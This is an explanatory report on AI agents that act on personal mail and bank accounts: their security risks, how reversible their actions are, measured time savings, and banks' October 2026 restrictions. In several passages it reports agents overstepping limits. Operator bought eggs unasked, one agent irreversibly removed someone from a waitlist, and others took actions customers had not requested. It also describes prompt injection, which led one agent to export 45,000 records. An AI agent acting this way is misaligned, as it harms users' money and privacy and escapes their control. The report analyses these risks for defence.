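# AI agents with access to personal and institutional data: security risks and the value of automating routine tasks

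## What people hand over when an agent does a routine task

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, as a chatbot does. Tools turn that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening web pages or submitting a payment. With a few tools, an agent can arrange appointments, pay bills or keep an office's records up to date. It can do so without oversight, meaning that no one reviews its actions before they take effect.

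People already use agents this way. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported in November that AI can now pay bills and move money for people. Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that large US banks were detecting customers' personal agents inside their accounts, often because the customer had given the agent a username or password. People use agents to save time on chores. What they hand over in return is harder to see, because much of it is access that the agent may never use.

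Most agents run in a loop. The model receives the user's request, standing instructions from the developer and a description of each tool. It replies with one action, such as a mailbox search for the word "electricity". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model works from. The model then picks its next action, and this repeats until it reports that it has finished. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested five current models in this kind of loop. The median session took between 3 and 12 turns, depending on the model.

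Definitions of "agent" differ in detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". This ability to plan separates an agent from older automation. A direct debit also pays the electricity bill unsupervised, but the customer chose beforehand which company may collect and from which account, and no email can change that. A calendar rule that declines invitations after six in the evening does nothing else. Either can go wrong (if the supplier bills too much, the debit collects it), yet the customer can know on the first day everything the arrangement is able to do. An agent paying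 the same bill works out anew each month which email is the bill and whose account number to copy from it.

### Paying the electricity bill, step by step

Suppose someone tells an agent to pay their electricity bill. The agent first searches their inbox for the bill. To find that one message, it needs to be able to search all of them, so it can also read bank statements, medical letters and password reset links. Searching doesn't change anything, but the same connection may also let the agent send or delete mail.

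It then opens the most likely message and picks out the payee and the amount. This step changes nothing outside the agent either, but it determines where the money will go, and it relies on text from outside the household. Anyone who knows the address can send a false invoice or a message worded to steer the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

Next the agent logs in to the bank. With the customer's own password, it can see balances, past payments and saved payees, and do anything the customer can do online. A digital key with narrower permissions would allow less. Making the payment takes one action. Finally the agent files the receipt, which requires permission to write to a folder and perhaps to move or relabel the email.

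How much of this the customer could take back depends on how reversible each action is, meaning whether someone can restore things to the way they were. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever wants to restore that state already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The paper grades actions as R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable, where a further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost), R3 (hard to recover, where someone else has to help or the effort has no clear limit) or R4 (irreversible, where nothing can recall or make good the effects). These definitions give roughly the following grades for the electricity bill.

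| Step | Grade | What an undo would take |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | R0 | Nothing, if the agent only reads |
| Pick out payee and amount | R0 | Nothing has changed outside the agent yet |
| Log in to the bank | R0 | Nothing, unless the agent alters a setting while inside |
| Pay | R2 to R4 | A refund, which depends on who received the money |
| File the receipt | R1 | Moving the file back, if the agent overwrote nothing |

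The payment covers three grades because its consequences depend on who receives the money. If the agent overpays the real supplier, a credit on the next bill corrects the error. If it pays a stranger by mistake, recovery depends on the bank's staff and the stranger's cooperation. If it pays a fraudster who has already moved the money on, there may be nothing left to recover. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, simply lists completing a financial settlement as irreversible. The agent chose the payee two steps earlier, at a point where the table shows nothing to undo.

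An agent that has read the inbox and can send messages can pass on what it read, and restoring a backup doesn't undo a disclosure. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises the grade to R4 for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs from existing tests and found 29 in which they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have done so in 18. Their rule caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. The grades are still judgements. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with the help of AI suggestions, and only 75 of the 148 ratings he gave matched the draft list.

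Arranging a meeting looks less risky. The agent reads the calendar and perhaps some mail, adds an entry and sends invitations. The user can delete the entry, but the invitations have gone to other people, which makes them R4 on this scale, though a mistaken one usually calls for no more than an apology. Irreversible actions aren't always serious, but even a small task can involve one that is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe an agent that, while exploring a booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore their place.

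An agent that corrects an address in a patient's file changes a single field, but it can read the whole file and often many others in the same system. If it enters the wrong address, a version history can supply the old one, but a letter may already have gone to the wrong house. Restoring the record can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a colleague's later edits every time there were any.

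The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way of rolling back an agent's decisions in only 27 of 435 works. Ways of reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face sort systems into five levels by how much the model's output controls the program. At the first level, the program only prints the output. At the second, the output determines which of several developer-written paths the program follows. At the third, the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as a payee and a sum. At the fourth, that of multi-step agents, the model also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, the only level that counts as "fully autonomous", the model writes new code and runs it. The bill-paying agent is at the fourth level because the model decides which of the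 developers' tools to use, when and how.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people grows as users cede control. People write safeguards for situations they foresee, and a system that composes its own steps will eventually act in ways those safeguards don't cover. Errors also compound, because the system bases each step on the last without a person checking in between. Operations that are safe individually may be harmful together. Users who have seen the system work many times are also more inclined to trust it when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance.

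They acknowledge that agents could have many benefits. An agent can help more as it becomes more autonomous, because it needs less guidance; one of their examples is an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases. Accurate agents could get more kinds of work done faster and leave people time for their families. They think agents might also improve fairness and produce results that better fit the individual user. However, they find no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy.

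Mitchell and colleagues drew on research papers, product pages, industry surveys and news, and took no measurements. Some of their examples point to causes other than autonomy. They warn, correctly, that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but the danger comes from the connection. A third-level system with a payment tool could transfer the money in a single call, while a far more autonomous system could not do so without access to the account.

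*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from what its tools let it do. It treats autonomy as a design choice about the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who only watches. In the paper's example, an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has a great deal of autonomy and almost no power to hurt anyone. Similarly, two bill-paying agents could use the same model, mailbox and bank login and differ only in whether the user confirms the payment.

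Usage data tentatively support this. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic also judged only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, to be irreversible. These are Claude's estimates of single actions out of context, and some look doubtful. Automatic cryptocurrency trading, for example, scored only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

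A controlled experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents of agents causing harm as offline tests, most of them paired with a version that removed only the hazard blamed in the report. In one test, a coding agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's test suite wipes the company's live database; in the paired version, the suite uses a temporary database. The model, the task and the agent's freedom to act were the same in both versions. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. Because every test was based on a report of something going wrong, these rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They do show that the same level of autonomy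 can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on what the agent can access.

The same experiment also contains the best evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' view. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the 135 sessions ended in harm. That user approved only what the task had asked for, and a tired person on a phone can't be expected to be as careful, but the result shows that review can stop errors that would otherwise go through. People do need to see an error in time to stop it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 public incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. Yet of the 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved agents acting largely on their own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues caution that such counts reflect what gets reported.

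Closing an agent's inbox to outsiders would remove only one route to harm. Exposure to strangers makes prompt injection possible, since an attacker needs somewhere to put the text, and in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial agents were prompt injections. But 62 of the 72 incidents in the same collection that did harm in real use involved no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists 92 safety failures without an adversary among 487 records.

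So the claim holds in a weaker form than Mitchell and colleagues give it. For a given task with given access, removing review makes harm more likely because people have fewer chances to stop errors. Across different tasks, autonomy is a poor guide to risk. An agent that can pay only the electricity company, and at most $200 a month, could run unwatched for years without putting more than that at stake each month. If an agent has the full bank login, one careless confirmation puts the whole balance at risk. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations, states that reversibility decreases as permitted autonomy rises, but its examples, a reversible change to stored code and irreversible commands to a chemical plant, differ in what the agent acts on. Buyers who want to check such things for a particular product will often find little information. *The 2025 AI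 Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

Harm from an agent with this kind of access has four main sources. An outside attacker can trick it, as when a request worded like routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. It can make a mistake on its own, such as paying last month's bill a second time. It can overreach in pursuit of its task, using access or taking actions that nobody authorised, as OpenAI's Operator did when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. And one fault can repeat across many users, as when the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications were released with that flaw.

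## How much time and money routine automation saves

The benefit people get from taking these risks is mostly saved time. The best measurements come from office trials of tools that could do less than a bill-paying agent. The trials ran between 2023 and early 2025, and most tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside Outlook, Word and Teams. It mainly summarised email threads, drafted replies and wrote up meetings, and a person decided what to do with the result. The savings therefore come from faster reading and writing, and are only indirect evidence of how much time people would save by handing over a whole task.

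### What assistants save at work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the most rigorous of these trials. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months and randomly gave half of them a Copilot licence. Microsoft, which employs three of the four authors, logged the time through its own software, so the figures don't rely on estimates. Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence cut this by 1.3 hours, or about 15 minutes per working day.

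Many people with a licence rarely opened the tool. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. This estimate assumes that regular users account for the whole difference between the two groups, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

The workers answered about as many email threads as before but spent less time on them. Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in stretches of at least half an hour, and spent about 50 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but need their coworkers' agreement to shorten meetings.

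Time savings look larger when people estimate their own. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial with 20,000 UK government employees in twelve organisations. Near the end, 7,115 of them chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from under 5 minutes to over an hour. The midpoints of the chosen ranges averaged 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The trial had no comparison group, and respondents were probably keener on Copilot than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month.

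Other estimates are lower. The estimate from a trial with 3,549 staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was 19 minutes saved a day (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average, which would be about 13 minutes of a 7.4-hour day.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve UK organisations, looked more closely at what its staff did with the output. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked staff to keep a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. If someone threw the output away, or did the task only because they had the tool, the department counted the time as a loss. Counting this way reduced the average saving from summarising emails from 0.6 hours to 0.2 and eliminated the saving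 on presentations. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours per task.

Scheduling, the closest of these tasks to the chores people give agents, had the worst result, taking 0.6 hours longer with Copilot after the adjustment. That figure is based on only 14 cases, but it contrasts with the cross-government survey, where people using the same tool in the same months reported saving about 9 minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling. The diaries have weaknesses too: about 70% of licence holders had volunteered for the pilot, only 32% returned a diary, and the time without Copilot was still a guess.

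The department therefore also timed people doing specific tasks, with six in one group and five in the other. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for those without it, and did so more accurately. Both groups spent about seven and a half minutes on emails. Copilot users took 25 minutes to analyse data in a spreadsheet, against 21 for the other group, and their answers were less accurate. Because the groups were so small, differences in skill could explain much of this.

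People can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of AI in software engineering, describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 20% to 24% faster on their own projects. The tools made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, and current ones are far better, but the programmers' error is a reason to trust logged time over estimates.

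### What agents save when they do the whole task

The largest reported savings come from Computer, an agent that the AI search company Perplexity released in 2026. It can browse, write code, create documents and use connected services until it has finished a job. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares it with Perplexity's search product, which answers questions and leaves the rest of the work to the user, across 10,000 pairs of sessions in which a user opened with nearly the same request in both products. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The paper puts the total time for a task at 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes with Search, a reduction of 87%. If the user's time is the total minus the agent's 26 minutes, the user spends about 10 minutes on a task with Computer.

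Matching the requests controls for people giving agents harder jobs than they give a search engine. The 269 minutes are largely an estimate of how long a person would have needed for the manual steps, which nobody timed. The researchers checked this estimate against a second one by a language model and against interviews with users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls the matching sound but points out that Perplexity co-authored a study of its own product. People may also send the same request to both products because Search didn't help them enough, which would favour the agent.

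The tasks were also much bigger than household chores. Research and analysis made up 26% of a sample of requests to Computer, and creating documents and other files made up another 19%. For the matched tasks, the researchers calculate that a professional using Search would equal the agent on cost only by completing all the manual steps in under 20 minutes, whereas most people can pay an electricity bill in much less time than that.

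The paper's cost model helps explain why task size matters. Every task has a fixed cost and a cost per step. An agent's fixed cost, which includes writing clear instructions and reviewing the result, is higher than a person's, but its cost per step is lower. Using an agent therefore saves effort only when the task has enough steps to make up for the work of delegating it.

### How often agents finish the job

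These savings also depend on the task completion rate, the share of tasks an agent finishes correctly. This rate varies widely with the kind of work. The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), leaderboards published by Steel.dev and Snorkel AI, and *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday requests.

| Test | Kind of task | Leading result |
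|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Shorter tasks on a desktop computer | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long tasks on a desktop computer | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| EverydayBench | Research, comparisons and plans using the live web | 54.5% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam V1.1 | Long professional workflows | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The OSWorld-Verified figure dates from August 2026 and the EverydayBench figure from November. Huang and colleagues did not test the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. But those two models still finish fewer than half of the tasks on the professional workflows.

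Scores depend heavily on whether partly finished tasks count. On OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it. Partial credit makes sense for a report that someone will read and correct, but the stricter score is the relevant one for tasks like payments, where the right amount with the wrong account number is worth nothing.

Tasks that are quick for a person can be hard for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the test in June, sorted its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Of those that take under half an hour, 11% were easy for the agents of the time and 44% were hard. Even short tasks can require reading a crowded screen and clicking in exactly the right place. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reported in October that the best agents still completed fewer than half of the tasks in REAL, a test in which they order food, send emails and book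 places to stay on copies of popular websites. Of these tests, REAL is the closest to household chores.

EverydayBench gives the most detail on what goes wrong. Huang and colleagues wrote 77 everyday requests from home and work, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. They decided in advance what a good result had to contain, but accepted different answers. A language model checked the agent's claims against the web pages the agent cited, then scored each part of the result from 1 to 5. It agreed with human markers about as well as they agreed with each other. To pass, a result needed at least 85% overall and no part below 3. Across 23 combinations of model and software, 32% of runs passed.

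Among four of the strongest systems, 72% of the parts that lost marks still scored 4 out of 5, often because a claim went slightly beyond its source. Other mistakes mattered more. One user wanted a quick look at the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but never looked up whether the area allowed such rentals, so someone who acted on the report could have bought a cabin they weren't allowed to rent out.

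These rates slightly overstate how well an unsupervised agent would do, because Huang and colleagues restarted runs that crashed or timed out. When they rescored the same outputs 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 69% to 61% as prices and availability changed. An agent can avoid some of this decline by booking immediately instead of leaving a recommendation for the user to act on at the weekend.

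Having a person involved still improves the work. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of office tasks spread over many files, 20 experts who could use agents clearly outperformed agents working alone. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since May.

Agents are also getting faster. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI measured about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Speed matters a lot if someone has to stay nearby to answer the agent's questions, but little if the agent works overnight.

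### Why minutes saved may not become output or leisure

Even when an agent finishes a task, workers have to put the time it frees to good use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks and accountants, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. Two years after its release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. This was true even of daily users and people who reported large gains.

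The workers' own accounts help explain the result. Among those who used chatbots, 85% said they used the time they saved for other work tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Humlum, quoted in Futurism, asked whether "the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward" is productive. If a clerk saves ten minutes on an email but spends them on a report that nobody reads, neither the clerk, who gets no extra rest, nor the employer benefits.

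Chatbots also create work. At workplaces that did nothing to promote them, about 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with roughly 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them or trained staff to use them. Reviewing AI output and making sure people used it properly made up 35% of the new work. Some of this work fell on people who had never used a chatbot, such as teachers who had to look for homework written by AI.

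Output may have risen even though pay stayed flat. Employers may have kept the gains, or workers may have produced better work for the same wage. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test this directly because they had company accounts only up to 2022. They found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots neither hired more people nor employed fewer than others.

In programming, it is easier to see where gains disappear because each stage leaves a record. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and software releases by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build and whether it was ready.

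Everyone who uses an agent has to spend time checking its work. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, giving instructions and checking the result takes c minutes, and the agent completes the task correctly with probability p. If the person catches every failure and then does the task by hand, the average saving is pT − c minutes, so the agent saves time on average only if p is greater than c/T.

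Suppose someone could pay a bill in five minutes. If asking an agent to pay it takes one minute and checking the payee, amount and account takes three, the agent has to be right more than 80% of the time to save any time on average, and a perfect agent saves one minute. For an hour-long task that needs ten minutes of instructions and checking, the agent only has to be right more than 17% of the time. At a 55% success rate, close to the best result on EverydayBench, it would save 23 minutes on average. The actual saving is probably larger, since many failures on EverydayBench needed a correction rather than a fresh start.

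If the user stops checking the bill, a perfect agent saves four minutes instead of one. Skipping the check therefore accounts for most of the time an agent can save on a small chore, but it also lets wrong payments through. Some people already skip it. In 36% of the scheduling entries in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, users reported that they had not checked the result or could not compare the checking time.

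### What a household could gain

In *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025), Brookings suggests that people let software sort their mail, arrange trips and pay the rent or mortgage each month. It argues that this would leave more time for interesting things, but doesn't estimate how much. The office trials don't answer this for households, because few people spend 11.7 hours a week on household email. A rough calculation with assumed figures can at least show what the time saved depends on.

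Suppose a household pays ten bills a month by hand at five minutes each, or 50 minutes. A perfect agent would save ten minutes a month with the checking time above, or 40 without checks. If an hour is worth $20 to the person, that is about $3 a month with checks or $13 without.

Late payments can cost a household more than the time spent on bills is worth. If a household has ten bills a month, pays one in 25 late and loses $30 each time, it loses an average of $12 a month. A household that pays one in five late loses $60, several times what the time is worth. An agent that reliably paid on time would be most valuable to people who find that hardest to do themselves.

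But a direct debit would prevent most of those fees without an agent or access to the inbox. The fair comparison is therefore between an agent and the automatic payments a household could already set up. An agent adds most where automatic payments don't work well, such as for one-off invoices, bills that someone should query before paying, or months when the account is too low for a direct debit to go through.

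Running the agent also costs money. On EverydayBench, a cheap model that passed a third of the tasks cost about $0.10 per task at list prices, while a stronger one that passed 39% cost almost nine times as much. Steel.dev lists one agent at $15.70 per task on the much longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0. At $0.10 per task, using an agent to handle ten bills a month would cost $1. At $15.70, the agent would cost more than it saved on almost any chore.

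People with disabilities may gain more than these averages suggest, because routine tasks can take them much more time or effort. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. A user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field", and one with hearing loss could relax in meetings because they could easily find missed details afterwards. In the cross-government trial, a person with dyspraxia said emails had become much easier to write.

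These are a few people's accounts of an office assistant, but the same reasoning applies to agents that act on a user's behalf. Filling in a form may exhaust someone with chronic pain, so an agent that does it saves them effort as well as time. Carers could also benefit, since they often manage another person's appointments and bills as well as their own. But they would be giving the agent access to the accounts of someone who may not be able to check what it does.

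### How many people delegate

Few individuals have used agents much so far. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In the four weeks to mid-June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used it, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. Weekly users had increased more than fivefold since January, with faster growth among people who weren't developers.

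These figures understate overall agent use because they leave out people who use other companies' agents, and because ChatGPT can also browse and run code. They also don't show why some people haven't tried Codex. Those people may distrust it, have no tasks for it or never have heard of it. Johnston and colleagues think context explains much of the difference between the groups, since businesses can give an agent the files it needs and have someone review its work.

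In the UK trials, some staff used Copilot less than they could have because they weren't sure whether their information was too sensitive. One colleague without a licence asked, "what you put in, where does it go?" Yet 82% of respondents in the cross-government trial would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

People also seem more willing to let an agent work unsupervised as they gain experience with it. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* cites the Anthropic study of its customers, which found that experienced users of its coding agent let it work with full autonomy in over 40% of sessions. But a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, so this is weak evidence that the same people would let an agent pay their bills unchecked.

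## How agents get into accounts, and why banks are blocking them

The bill-paying agent needs access to the customer's mailbox and bank account. The customer can give it a password, or the bank can issue an access token, a revocable digital key that lets the agent's software in without a password. Both are credentials, meaning anything that proves the right to use an account. The choice between them affects how much the agent can do and whether the bank can tell that an agent is using the account.

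### Passwords and access tokens

The customer can give the agent a password by typing it into the agent's settings or pasting it into the chat. The agent's software then opens the bank's website in a browser it controls and fills in the login form. If the bank asks for a one-time code, the customer passes it on, or the agent finds it in the customer's inbox if the bank sends codes by email. Some products let the customer log in and then hand the browser over to the agent. The agent never receives the password, but it can still do anything the customer can until the session ends. If it can also read the inbox, it could use password reset links to get into accounts the customer never meant to share.

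Banks usually issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. The agent's software sends the customer to the bank's login page, along with a list of the permissions it is requesting. The customer logs in there, so the software never receives the password. The bank then shows the customer what they are about to allow. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, for instance, a customer agrees to link an account to an outside company by selecting "Connect". Once the customer agrees, the bank sends the software a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for a token.

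From then on, the software attaches the token to every request. The bank checks that the token is still valid and that its scope, the set of actions it permits, covers the request. If the scope covers only reading transactions, the bank will refuse a payment even if the model has made a mistake or an attacker has tricked it.

| | Password | Access token |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Anything the customer can do online | Only what the scope permits |
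| How the customer ends access | Changing the password, which also cuts off anything else that uses it | Removing that one connection |
| What the bank's logs show | A login by the customer, perhaps from an unfamiliar device | Which company's software made each request |
| Whether the bank can tell agent from customer | Only by guessing from clues such as speed or location | Yes, if the software is registered as an agent |

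Ending access sometimes takes longer than the table suggests. Changing a password may leave an open session running, and some revoked tokens keep working until they expire, which can take an hour or so. Neither step undoes what the agent has already done, such as adding a new payee. Tokens can also leak, and a thief can often do anything the stolen token's scope allows.

An agent's permissions can only be as narrow as the provider allows. Google lets software request permission to send Gmail messages without reading any, but it offers no permission to read only the messages from an electricity company, so an agent looking for one bill gets access to the whole inbox. British banks offer an arrangement better suited to paying bills, called a variable recurring payment, in which a customer lets outside software make payments up to a set amount each time and a set total each month.

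Some banks also have tools for sharing an account with another person. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* describes "Delegate Tools", which let a customer limit what a representative can see and do. A customer who shares a password with an agent gives it more power than the bank would encourage them to give an accountant or a relative.

A good token lets the bank identify the software that sent a request, but the bank still can't tell whether the customer asked for that action, the model misunderstood the customer, or a stranger's email prompted the model to take it.

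### What the banks reported in October 2026

In mid-October 2026, three of the largest US banks said they would restrict outside agents. On a results call on 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it was blocking some services that use customers' credentials to let agents move money (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). He called the practice insecure, and the bank said it was working on a safer way to let agents in.

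Bank of America followed a day later. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and that it is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments agents authorise. Citi does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms.

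The reasons became clearer on 22 October, when Mills (2026) published in *Scoop* the Axios report behind the CBS News story about agents inside customers' accounts. Customers who shared their logins were violating most banks' guidelines, which require people to log in themselves. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to take actions the customer had not requested, and bank executives called the situation horrifying.

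Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed what an agent was doing. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to identify different agents, and to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from a rogue one that had got into the account. Some banks were planning for the "day after" a serious incident, including how to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access.

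Mills also reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, but the bank's spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". These statements can both be true, since Morgan Stanley may have acted before anything went wrong, seen agents that it didn't consider rogue, or missed some rogue agents.

The evidence for rogue behaviour is thin. Mills relied mainly on unnamed sources and did not say how many incidents there had been or describe any customer who had lost money. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and EconoTimes pointed out that Axios named banks that were responding to the problem but did not say that each had confirmed an incident.

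The claim that agents ignored their instructions is also weakened by the fact that a bank sees what an agent does in the account, but not what the customer told it to do. If a customer tells an agent to get an overdraft fee refunded, contacting the call centre is a sensible way to do it, but to the bank it may look the same as an agent exceeding its instructions. The claim that customers share their passwords is much easier to believe, because it requires only that they do something convenient that their banks have told them not to do.

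American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium in which 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% of organisations across industries. Darwinium sells tools for this, so it has an interest in the result. Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) warns banks that they may already have limited visibility of agents if they don't offer secure connections for outside software. Akoya sells those connections, but its warning is sound because a password doesn't show whether the customer or an agent entered it.

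Mills reported that most banks now allow read-only access or are moving towards it. They already give it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. With read-only access, the bill-paying agent could check that the balance covers the electricity bill and that last month's payment went through, but the customer would have to pay the bill. This prevents the agent from taking the step that is hardest to undo. It doesn't protect privacy, since the agent could still disclose the transactions it reads.

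### What banks stand to lose

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. Meta's launch of an assistant called Muse in September 2026 added to fears that agents would move idle cash out of checking accounts. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo that put the average rate on US checking accounts at 0.1%, while other accounts paid between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined profits.

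Customers would gain what the banks would lose. Someone with $10,000 in a checking account at the average rate earns $10 a year. At 3.3% to 5%, they would earn $330 to $500. The extra $320 to $490 is two to three times the value of the time saved by an agent that pays a household's ten monthly bills unchecked, which was about $13 a month, or $156 a year, in the earlier calculation. But most people could get most of this benefit by moving their savings once by hand, without giving an agent any access.

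Banks also worry about losing contact with customers. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco said that people may start opening their agent instead of their bank's app. Banks are meanwhile building their own assistants (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*).

The security concerns may still be genuine. Read-only access stops a hijacked agent from emptying an account, but it also stops an agent working as intended from moving savings to a competitor, so banks could favor it for security, to keep deposits, or both. Their motives will be easier to judge once they have the safer tools they say they are building. If security was the main concern, they should then be willing to let agents make small payments to known payees or move money between a customer's own accounts, including accounts at other banks.

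Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, though officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent to make transactions. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a body that sets standards for logging in, also thinks the banks are right to restrict agents for now. He told Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, that agents need credentials a bank can check. The customer would hold a digital identity document, and the agent would present signed proof that the customer had authorised it to do specific things within set limits. Sweden and Norway already have widely used digital identities for banking. US states issue their own digital licences, but Shikiar said most people don't know what to do with them.

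### What has happened since

In November, banks turned to their terms of service. Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act once the customer has given it access, Song Tae-seop (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree. PNC and Citizens also changed their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms on outside AI tools from 24 November, which apply to anyone who keeps using its online services. Colliander reported that these terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, including their mistakes.

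By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers in this way, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

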